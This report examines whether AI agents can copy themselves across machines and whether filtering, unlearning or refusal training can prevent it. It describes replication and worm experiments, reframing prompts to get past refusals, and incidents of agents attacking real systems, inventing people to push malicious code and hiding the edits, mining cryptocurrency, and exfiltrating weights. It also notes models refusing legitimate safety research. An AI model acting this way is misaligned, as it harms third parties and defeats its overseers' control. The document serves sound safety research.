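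For the end-to-end test, the researchers configured eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. They put an agent on one of them and instructed it to find the others, copy itself across and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of its five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models completed every step. But 华尔街见闻 reports that the model GLM-5.2 installed on the devices was a different one, with 8 billion parameters. The Claude and GPT models in the Palisade tests also installed a different model rather than copies of themselves.

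In a further experiment, the researchers let small models leave notes for later copies. The first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and the best of the later generations managed it 84% of the time. The weights had not changed, so the later copies did better only because they could read what had gone wrong before. A population of copies could therefore get better at spreading without any training, and the first generation's success rate is a poor guide to how well later ones will do.

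These results don't show a small model spreading between television boxes on its own. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". He also tested a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on a cheap computer that controls devices in his house. He gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial, but it gives some idea of how much ability a model loses when it has to fit on a single cheap device.

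Even a successful worm of this type would be slow and have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If the number doubled every three days and the worm never ran out of devices to infect, it would spread from one device to two million in about nine weeks. At its peak, the criminal network Kimwolf had over two million infected devices, largely cheap television boxes and routers. The researchers estimate that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with the combined output of about 40 data-centre chips. A company could rent that much computing power without anyone noticing, so the danger is that nobody could simply switch the worm off.

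### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman measured how fast small open-weight models had been improving and extended the trend. They estimated that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and that small self-copying models "may be possible soon after". Some news reports made a stronger claim. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters story, reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman forecast only that small models would by then reach the level at which GLM-5.2 passed a simplified test.

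A small model had arguably replicated already. In May, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, copied itself from machine to machine across three continents. But it was moving between servers with powerful chips, where the standard software for running a model works as intended. The device test was harder in this respect but easier in others, since the agent didn't have to break through any login. Whether small models can replicate depends on which machines they have to copy themselves onto.

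The forecast runs until the end of December 2026. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), published in November, is relevant to what would happen if the forecast came true, though it does not test it. It argues that large language models need so much storage and computing power that the covert spread of a current one would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument is strongest for models like the one that takes up 119 gigabytes. It is weaker for a model with 8 billion parameters, and weaker still when the host is a television box whose owner never checks what it is doing.

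### How much the simplifications matter

The sharpest public criticism of the device study came from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, whom Nolan quotes. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed.

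The point about instructions is correct, but it is a weak objection to a test of capability. Someone who releases a worm also launches it and tells it to spread. The point would be a good objection to a claim that models are likely to escape on their own initiative, but neither the device study nor the Palisade study measured how likely that is.

The missing login is a more serious problem. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge it and therefore describe their results as an upper bound. They say they concentrated on what happens after the break-in because other tests had already shown that models are good at finding and exploiting flaws. Air and colleagues give a similar answer about their weak targets, and mention Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a test environment, but did not copy its weights. So there is separate evidence for breaking into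 realistic systems and for installing a copy afterwards, and an agent that could do both would be a serious concern. But the weaker models in these studies failed at joining steps together, so we can't assume that success at each part separately means success at the whole task.

The open login also matters less for some devices than for others. Criminals were able to build a network of two million television boxes and routers because many of these products have poor security and rarely get updates. A test without a login is unrealistic even for these devices, but it has some relevance to them, whereas we would learn almost nothing from it about a bank's servers.

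No single obstacle blocks every route to self-replication. An agent that rents its machines needs money and has to pass identity checks, which every model in RepliBench failed in 2025. A worm avoids both, but it needs a steady supply of badly defended machines that can run a model. In the end-to-end tests, agents either spread as worms or started with open access, so there is much less recent evidence about agents that would have to pay for their machines.

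There is also little evidence about what happens after the copying. The Palisade chain lasted under three hours, and nobody was trying to stop it. A real population of copies would face owners who reinstall their machines, companies that fix the flaws, and investigators who look for the traffic. RepliBench found that keeping a foothold was among the models' weakest skills, and the newer studies did not retest this with newer models. The AI Security Institute named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as an important next step when it published RepliBench. Later researchers have run end-to-end tests, but not yet with realistic security.

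## Is there anything to remove that would take the ability away?

Nearly every step of replication is also part of an ordinary job, so a developer trying to filter out the ability would find little to delete. The material specific to replication mostly concerns fraud, break-ins and concealment. Removing it would block some methods, but an agent that pays to rent servers needs almost none of it.

### The steps and the jobs that share them

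The table lists the main steps. Its last column favors the case for filtering, since it includes anything people would learn mainly to commit or stop a crime.

| Step | Ordinary job that uses the same skill | Knowledge peculiar to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Get money and accounts | Freelance programming, bookkeeping, opening accounts for a business | Forging identity documents, phishing |
| Get computing power | Renting and setting up cloud servers | Breaking into other people's machines |
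| Move files | Making backups, moving a website to a new host | Very little, apart from disguising a large transfer |
| Set up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Installing AI software for a company | None |
| Keep it running | Maintaining any online service | Hiding from owners and investigators |

A filter would find almost nothing to remove for the two rows about moving files and setting up a model, yet those steps account for all of the Claude models' improvement in the tests by Air and colleagues. To remove these skills, a classifier would have to flag manuals for file-transfer programs and forum threads about graphics drivers. A model trained without that material would be of little use to the theatre that wanted a booking page.

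Even the material in the last column is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Banks train staff to spot forged documents, and security teams study break-ins to prevent them. Much of what they write is public and includes the same facts a criminal would want.

### Why weakening one step achieves little

Replication takes a sequence of steps and fails if any necessary step fails. This seems to make the developer's job easier, because blocking one necessary step should be enough. Some arithmetic shows when one is enough.

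Suppose replication takes 20 steps, the agent must complete all of them, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at any other. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at each step completes all 20 steps 36% of the time (0.95^20). Raising the success rate to 99% per step raises this to 82%, so a small gain in general reliability more than doubles the chance of success.

Suppose that a filter removes some of the knowledge needed for one step, and success at that step falls from 95% to 50%. The agent then completes the chain 19% of the time (0.95^19 × 0.5), about half as often as before. But if it can try that step three times, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5^3), and its chance of completing the chain rises to 33%.

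| Success at each of the other 19 steps | Success per try at the filtered step | Tries at that step | Success over the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% (no filter) | 1 | 36% |
| 95% | 50% | 1 | 19% |
| 95% | 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 99% | 50% | 1 | 41% |
| 95% | 5% | 1 | 2% |
| 95% | 5% | 20 | 24% |

A developer who filters one step while improving the model in other ways can end up with a model that replicates more often, as the 41% in the table shows. The new model is worse than the old one at the filtered step, but it makes fewer mistakes at every other step.

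The calculation understates the effect of filtering because it treats each try as independent, while a model that lacks a fact will often fail the same way every time. Some steps also don't allow many tries, since a bank that catches one forged document may close the account. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the agent can't look up the missing fact or take another route.

A filter on a single step therefore works only if it pushes the success rate at that step close to zero, no other route avoids the step, and the agent can't find the missing information elsewhere. No model passed the identity check in RepliBench, so that step came close to meeting the first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because a worm can spread without facing an identity check.

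### A worm that looked things up

The best evidence on whether an agent can replace missing knowledge comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. They did not fine-tune the model. They ran the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. No one helped the worm after it started.

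On average, the worm correctly identified the flaws in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and put copies of itself on 20.4. Its longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The 23.1 machines it controlled were 70% of the network, but the paper gives 73.8%, which matches the share of the identified flaws that the worm went on to exploit.

The conditions were easy. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The copies were also less complete than those in the Palisade tests. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a suitable chip, and copies on the others were designed to send their requests to a model running elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model for all the copies on a shared pool of chips. In a separate test, the worm succeeded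 in setting up the model on a new machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

Guan and colleagues use these results to argue that evaluators had underestimated small models. They distinguish the information available to a model from its ability to reason and decide. Information comes either from training or from the context, which is the text available to the model as it works. A small model holds fewer facts in its weights, so it might correctly identify the kind of flaw a website has but fail because its weights don't contain the exact command to use. If the harness supplies that command when it is needed, the model can continue. On this view, small models failed earlier tests mainly because they lacked facts, which are easier to supply than reasoning ability.

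The strongest support for this comes from three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The model can't have learned about them in training, so it knew as little about them as any data filter could have ensured. When the harness gave it published information about the flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). For two of the flaws, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts with only a single document of public instructions.

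Filtering out the whole subject might still work better than these figures suggest. The model's training data contained nothing about the three new flaws, but it presumably covered many similar ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that the supplied text works partly as a cue that helps the model use related knowledge from its training. A model trained without any writing on computer attacks would have less of this knowledge to use. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* give some reason for doubt, since they did well when given biology abstracts in the prompt, but answering a question about an abstract is much easier than breaking into a computer.

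The worm identified the right flaw in 82% of attempts and gained full control in 44%. In about two thirds of the cases where it found the flaw but failed to gain control, it had chosen a suitable technique but written faulty code. Its main weakness was therefore a lack of careful programming, a skill developers try to improve in every new model. Most individual attempts failed, but the worm still ended up controlling most of the network because other copies later retried the machines where one had failed.

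The harness supplied skill as well as facts. When the worm had to install itself, the model kept making mistakes with the software that a copy needs. The researchers gave it ready-made tools for the routine parts and left it to deal with whatever went wrong. It then installed a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Even a filter that somehow removed skill at installing software would have had a limited effect on this worm, because whoever builds the harness can put much of that skill into ordinary programs. A filter might do more to hinder an agent that starts copying itself without human planning, since it would not have tools made for the purpose.

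### Removing knowledge of cyberattacks

Breaking into computer systems is the step best suited to filtering, because its literature is the easiest to recognise. Supporters argue that catalogues of known flaws and guides to exploiting them are easy to detect, and that most customers never need them. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wants to test how far a developer can filter out offensive hacking without harming other software skills. He points out that many proposed methods of controlling AI systems rely on computer security, so a model that knows less about attacks should be easier to contain. He calls the task "plausibly difficult", though he had thought the same about filtering biology.

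Filtering individual tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, might suit this subject better than filtering whole documents, since a long programming tutorial may contain only one paragraph on attacks. But paragraphs about security flaws often also cover how to write safe code, so a model trained without them might write programs with more flaws.

According to ITPro, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, a model it sells, during training. In AISI tests reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Opus 4.7 could still do nearly half of the expert-level tasks, averaging 48.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4%, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with much stronger cyber skills, averaged 68.6%. We can't tell how much ability Anthropic's efforts removed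 without scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without them.

Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company chose not to train Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. This differs from data filtering because it limits the tasks a model practises, not the texts it reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the two models with Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time.

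| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete takeovers in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working attacks on Firefox flaws, out of 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic trained neither Opus model on cyber tasks, yet the number of working attacks on Firefox flaws rose from 22 to 131. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in ability. According to The Decoder, AISI likewise regards attack skill across the field as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. We would expect this if most of the skill came from ordinary software work.

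The same table also contains the best evidence that the ability is partly separable. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at turning them into working attacks. The two were similar in many other areas, and Opus 5 was ahead in some, so general ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Exploiting a flaw in a modern browser is a specialised skill, and a model that hasn't been trained in it may lag for some time. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because the models may differ in size and in many details of their training.

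Leaving out cyber practice seems to be a precaution that does little harm to coding ability. Opus 5 scored higher than every other model on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, and on another coding test it came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model.

It would do less against a worm, which can spread through badly maintained networks without attacking a modern browser. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks, where an attacker has to move from machine to machine. The model completed one network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a harder network with antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside.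 No one was defending these networks, so the tests didn't measure how the model would do against people trying to stop it.

### Removing writing about oversight and rogue AI

Text about how people monitor and control AI systems is another candidate for removal. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) develops a method of unlearning that is harder to reverse. One reason it gives for the work is that models may learn about the safeguards developers use on them, and future models might use this knowledge to get around those safeguards.

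Material about AI oversight has some of the properties that made dangerous biology filterable. A description of what makes a particular monitor flag something is precise, appears in few places and is hard to guess from general knowledge. Removing this material should also do little harm to the model's coding ability, because papers about AI oversight teach little about programming. It would mainly hurt researchers who want the model's help with safety work.

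But the filter would mostly affect concealment, and an agent can copy files or start a server without knowing how its developer monitors it. It could also learn a good deal while working. When a firewall blocks a transfer, the error message often reveals the restriction, and the general techniques of logging and access control are part of system administration. The proposal could make a model worse at avoiding its developer's monitors, which would be useful, without making it worse at replication.

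Removing stories and discussions of rogue AI, or adding documents about well-behaved AI, is meant to change what a model tends to do, not its ability to replicate. Tice and colleagues got better results from adding documents than from filtering. They suggest that their filtered model was ignorant, since it had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model trained on them learned about the harmful option and the better choice together. They think a mixture of the two methods may work best in some cases.

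### Leaving out training on long tasks

If cyber skill improves along with general skill as an agent, a developer could also leave out the training that builds the general skill. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on tasks with tools, where it has to plan, notice mistakes and try again. In 2024 Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two co-authors argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Their main worry was that nobody could test such agents safely. A developer could address this worry by training only on short tasks.

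Leaving out the training would probably have a large effect, because small losses in reliability compound over the 20-step chain. If reliability fell from 99% to 95% per step, success over the chain would fall from 82% to 36%. Unlike a filter on a single step, leaving out the training would weaken every step, so an agent couldn't make up for it by looking up one missing fact.

But a customer's 20-step task would fail just as often. According to Anthropic, the largest improvements in Opus 5 over its predecessor were in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, which this approach would give up. In one example, an engineer at a trading firm used the model to build a feed of market data for a new exchange in a single session. There was no live feed to check the work against, so the model wrote its own test program. An agent that can do this has much of the ability it needs to install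 itself on an unfamiliar machine and confirm that the copy works.

A good harness can also make up for some missing training. The small model in the worm study was poor at long tasks. It tended to repeat failed attacks and lose track of passwords it had found. Guan and colleagues compensated by splitting the work into short stages and keeping records outside the model. Agentic training had not been deliberately withheld from their model, so the study doesn't show how far a harness could compensate for that. It does suggest that a model with weak long-horizon autonomy can still be part of a system that operates for a week.

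A fair test would compare two models, identical except that only one had long agentic training, on replication and on paid software work. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 doesn't meet this standard, because general agentic training was part of what Anthropic was trying to improve.

### Systems that only answer questions

The most radical proposal is to build AI that doesn't act at all. In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed such a design, called Scientist AI. One part would develop explanations of the available data, and another would weigh those explanations to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

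Such a system might well be safer than an agent, because it would have had fewer chances in training to learn that gaining computing power or getting around restrictions helps it succeed. This would make it less likely to replicate without being told to.

Designing a model to be non-agentic wouldn't necessarily remove the ability. Suppose a model can accurately predict what an expert administrator would type next. A short program, called a harness, could run each predicted command and report the result back, which would turn the model into an agent. A non-agentic design therefore protects people only while the model's owner refuses to connect it to tools and keeps the weights away from anyone who would.

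How much the rule limits coding depends on how strictly the owner applies it. A system that only answers questions could still write a function or explain an error message. It couldn't run the program, see it fail and fix it, so a person would have to run the code and report each result back. The theatre's manager, who doesn't know which software package the server needs, would have to hire somebody to do this. That limitation would be reasonable for a scientific adviser, but companies buy coding agents largely to avoid this work.

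### Experiments on removing skills

Most experiments on removing abilities have targeted facts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies try to make a model forget particular data, although developers may also want to remove unsafe skills. The newest work, including Glarou and Jaggi's tests on medicine, has the same emphasis.

A few experiments come closer to removing a skill. The survey describes ToolDelete, by Cheng and Amiri, as the first unlearning framework designed to remove a model's ability to use a particular tool. This might help if replication depended on one tool, but many programs can move a file between two computers, and an agent that can read a manual could learn to use another.

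*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) studies unlearning in language and arithmetic. Arithmetic counts as a skill here because a model that can do it can solve problems it has never seen. Fine-tuning quickly reverses ordinary unlearning, so the researchers put one model through unlearning and then trained a second to imitate its outputs. The second model copied the first's behaviour but not the ability still hidden in it. When retrained on the unwanted skill, the second model relearned it about as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

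This shows that developers can sometimes remove a skill thoroughly. It is less encouraging for replication, because the method needs examples that separate the unwanted skill from the wanted ones. Anyone can recognise an arithmetic problem, but there is no similarly clear line between copying a model to a new server and copying a booking page to one.

Roland and colleagues trained a model on ordinary code and put Lisp, a less common programming language, into a removable module. With the module switched off, the model got worse at predicting Lisp and remained nearly as good at predicting everything else. They did not test whether it could write a working program. Even if the result carried over to working programs, removing a language is much easier than removing the ability to program. A person who knows several programming languages can learn another from its manual, and a capable model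 might do the same.

The same researchers also tested incomplete labels, which would surely be a problem for a skill that a model picks up from many kinds of text. They left half of the training data unlabelled and compared their models with an ordinary model trained on all of it. On the removed subjects, a filtered model did as well as the ordinary model had after 85% of its training, while the model with removable modules did as well as the ordinary model had after 60%. Removable modules therefore worked much better than filtering when labels were missing, but the model still retained a good deal of what the researchers wanted to remove.

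Part of a working agent's skill may be stored outside its weights. *OBLIVION* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild a "skill", meaning a package of instructions and helper programs, after their operators withdraw it. The agents work from what remains, such as old helper programs, memory entries and records of earlier tasks. The same issue would arise with copies that leave notes for one another, as the small models did in Zhou and Freeman's study.

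No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed the skills needed for replication from a capable model and then checked whether it was still good at ordinary software work. O'Brien's proposal on hacking knowledge comes closest. A convincing experiment would have to give both the filtered and unfiltered models a browser, a good harness and several tries, and include both a route that uses rented servers and one that requires a break-in. If the filtered model failed at both routes but could still build and maintain the theatre's website, that would be strong evidence that replication depends on something a developer can remove.

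## Can models be trained not to do it?

Training can make a model refuse many requests to replicate itself. It can also make an agent more likely to stay within its instructions when nobody has mentioned replication. Neither effect is reliable yet. Refusal training, the more familiar method, applies to requests, so its usefulness depends on what a person asks for.

### How a model learns to refuse

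Before refusal training, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. The developer collects requests the model should decline, such as how to break into a router, and similar ones it should answer, such as how to secure one. People or other models write or choose the better reply to each request, and training adjusts the weights to make such replies more likely. Later, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them, marking down both help with harmful requests and needless refusals.

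The model learns from these examples which features of a request usually call for a refusal. It can use only the text it is given, which includes the request, the harness's instructions and the results of earlier commands. It can't check who is asking, what the same person asked for in another session, or what will happen to the finished work. So its response depends on what the request says, including any purpose the person claims, and rewording the request can change the response.

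Refusal training has one clear advantage over data filtering, since it only requires the model to detect bad uses of a skill, without removing everything that teaches the skill from its training data.

### When someone openly orders a copy

The replication tests by Air and colleagues show how much refusals help when a model is explicitly told to replicate. GPT-5.4 complied in 36 of 82 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 36 of 40. The last column of the table counts every refusal as a failure.

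| Model | Runs | Refused | Success when it went ahead | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first round | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second round | 114 | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third round | 421 | 78% | 6% | 1% |

Refusals more than halved GPT-5.4's success rate but barely changed Opus 4.6's. With GPT-5.4, a person would need about seven runs on average to get one working copy, instead of three. That is a real obstacle for someone who gives up after one or two tries, but someone who made ten runs would still have about a 79% chance of at least one copy (1 − (70/82)^10), if the runs were independent.

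The runs probably aren't independent, which helps the attacker, because a person who finds wording the model accepts can keep using it. Air and colleagues framed their prompts in seven ways, including as a hacking competition, a research project and a safety evaluation. They found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that reframing the task could get round the refusals. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate went from 62% to zero and then to 78% over three rounds that used the same weights against different targets.

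Refusals could still slow a worm, because every new copy has to comply with the instructions. In the third round, Qwen produced six working copies in 421 runs. At that rate, a copy would need about 70 attempts to produce another, compared with about 16 if it never refused. But someone who builds a worm on an open-weight model can fine-tune away the refusals before releasing it.

A higher refusal rate isn't always better. Air and colleagues owned the machines under attack, so the models that went ahead did no harm. A company testing its own defences would want the same help, but a model can't tell that company from a criminal who has copied its wording. Developers have to choose how many honest testers to turn away, and different choices may partly explain why GPT-5.4 refused so much more often than Opus 4.6.

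### When each step looks ordinary

According to Air and colleagues, the Qwen models often refused because the prompt asked for "unauthorized access" to the second machine. A person who rents that machine doesn't need to break into it.

Suppose this person asks an agent to rent a server with a suitable chip. In a second session they ask it to copy a large folder to the server, and in a third they ask for a script that restarts a program whenever the server reboots. The theatre that wanted a booking page could have made nearly the same requests. A model that refused them would be useless for system administration, and nothing in any one session shows that the requests belong together. Air and colleagues did not test requests divided like this, but refusal training is unlikely to make a model decline them.

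A narrower rule might work for models whose weights are private. Almost no customer has a legitimate reason to ask such a model to copy its own weights to an outside server, so the developer could train it to refuse whenever it recognises the files. The same rule would block ordinary use of an open-weight model, since companies download these models to install them. It also wouldn't have stopped the Claude and GPT agents in the Palisade tests, because they were installing Qwen rather than copying their own weights.

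Training a model to be suspicious of anything that resembles replication would also block useful work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the research.

### When nobody asks

An agent doing a legitimate job may take computing power that nobody granted it. Nobody asked it to do this, so it has no harmful request to refuse, and the developer has to train its general conduct. One way is to give the model practice tasks in which it could succeed by overstepping its instructions, and reward it for staying within them or admitting that it can't finish.

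To prevent unauthorised replication, the most useful thing to teach an agent is to use only the machines, accounts and money granted by someone entitled to grant them. An agent that followed this rule wouldn't install itself on a stranger's server, even if each command looked harmless. The developer also wouldn't need a list of harmful content.

### What agents have done unasked

*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes an early case in which an agent they were training diverted some of their computing power to mining cryptocurrency. No one had prompted it to do this, and the researchers found out from a firewall alert. They described the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent by trial and error with tools.

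The best-documented cases come from security tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Each model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, which involves finding data hidden on a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected.

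Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it within the hour before the library removed it, and Mythos 5 used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. It searched for the target elsewhere, broke into unrelated systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

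The other major incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

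In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

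The institute partly blames its own mistakes. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without overstepping. The institute also hadn't told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because it thought alignment training made such instructions unnecessary. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

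These tests removed protections that ordinary customers' agents have, so they are a poor guide to how often such things happen in daily use, though similar behaviour does occur there. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recounts media reports that an Australian's agent, which was supposed to book a place in an early gym class, hacked the gym's system and cancelled somebody else's booking. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this "genie-like behavior" because the agent grants the wish in a way its owner didn't intend.

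### Knowing the limit and ignoring it

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as something close to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It withdrew that account in September, after experiments with the records. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident separately to fresh instances of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned towards whichever interpretation let it continue.

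The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious software, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them. Only a blunt statement that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped the upload every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

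Reminders worked only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a message restating the limits of the task, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard against replication, because a replicating agent has to work through many steps and may have read its instructions hours before it reaches a machine it shouldn't touch.

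Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same gap between what the model said and what it did in the AI Security Institute's incident. They restarted the worst run just before the agent submitted its malicious code, using a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 statements to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model usually said when asked that attacking would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

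The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons supported continuing. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

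Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a developer can't establish that an agent respects authorisation by asking it what it would do. The same caution would apply to Tice and colleagues' test, which used written choices.

### Survival or excess of zeal

In the July incidents, the agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish what they had been told to do. A desire to stay alive would also give an agent a reason to copy itself, but it isn't needed to explain these incidents. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise in its own cases. Mythos 5 did look for cryptocurrency, but this was to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account, which it needed to upload its software. The institute likewise attributes its agents' actions to the exercise, and reports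 that none of them tried to break out of the test environment.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from another of Anthropic's replays. Researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When they restarted the model from the point where it found its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. A model seeking access or power for its own sake would have had little reason to stop.

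Models also often cut corners when no real person is involved. UK AISI had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*.

Some evidence is harder to explain this way. Mining cryptocurrency was not an obvious step in any task that the Alibaba-linked researchers had set. Models have also acted to protect themselves in experiments designed to provoke such behavior. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. So a model can attempt self-exfiltration without being told to, but this one did so after being trained on those documents, and it may have been protecting its values more than its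 existence.

Researchers can't observe a model's motives directly, and models' own accounts of them are unreliable. In one set of questions, 13% of Mythos 5's answers included an admission of possible harm, compared with 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias in the model's reasoning comes from a push to complete tasks, but say this is difficult to establish.

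An agent may copy itself to complete a task, as over half of the models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tried to do, so the absence of a survival drive would not rule out replication. But the motive affects what a developer should do. Over-zealous agents should respond to clear limits, solvable tasks and permission to give up, and the research model's behaviour suggests that permission to give up can make a large difference.

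### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic's newer models do much better on tests modelled on these incidents. In Anthropic's own simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined why the models sometimes did not try.

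| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

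The last column gives different reasons for the two zeros. Opus 5.5 did not attack mainly because it judged the attack to be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mainly found no workable way to do it. GPT-5.5 might attack more often if the attack were easier, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this rise in September. So newer models don't behave better as a rule, though Anthropic's have improved since Mythos 5.

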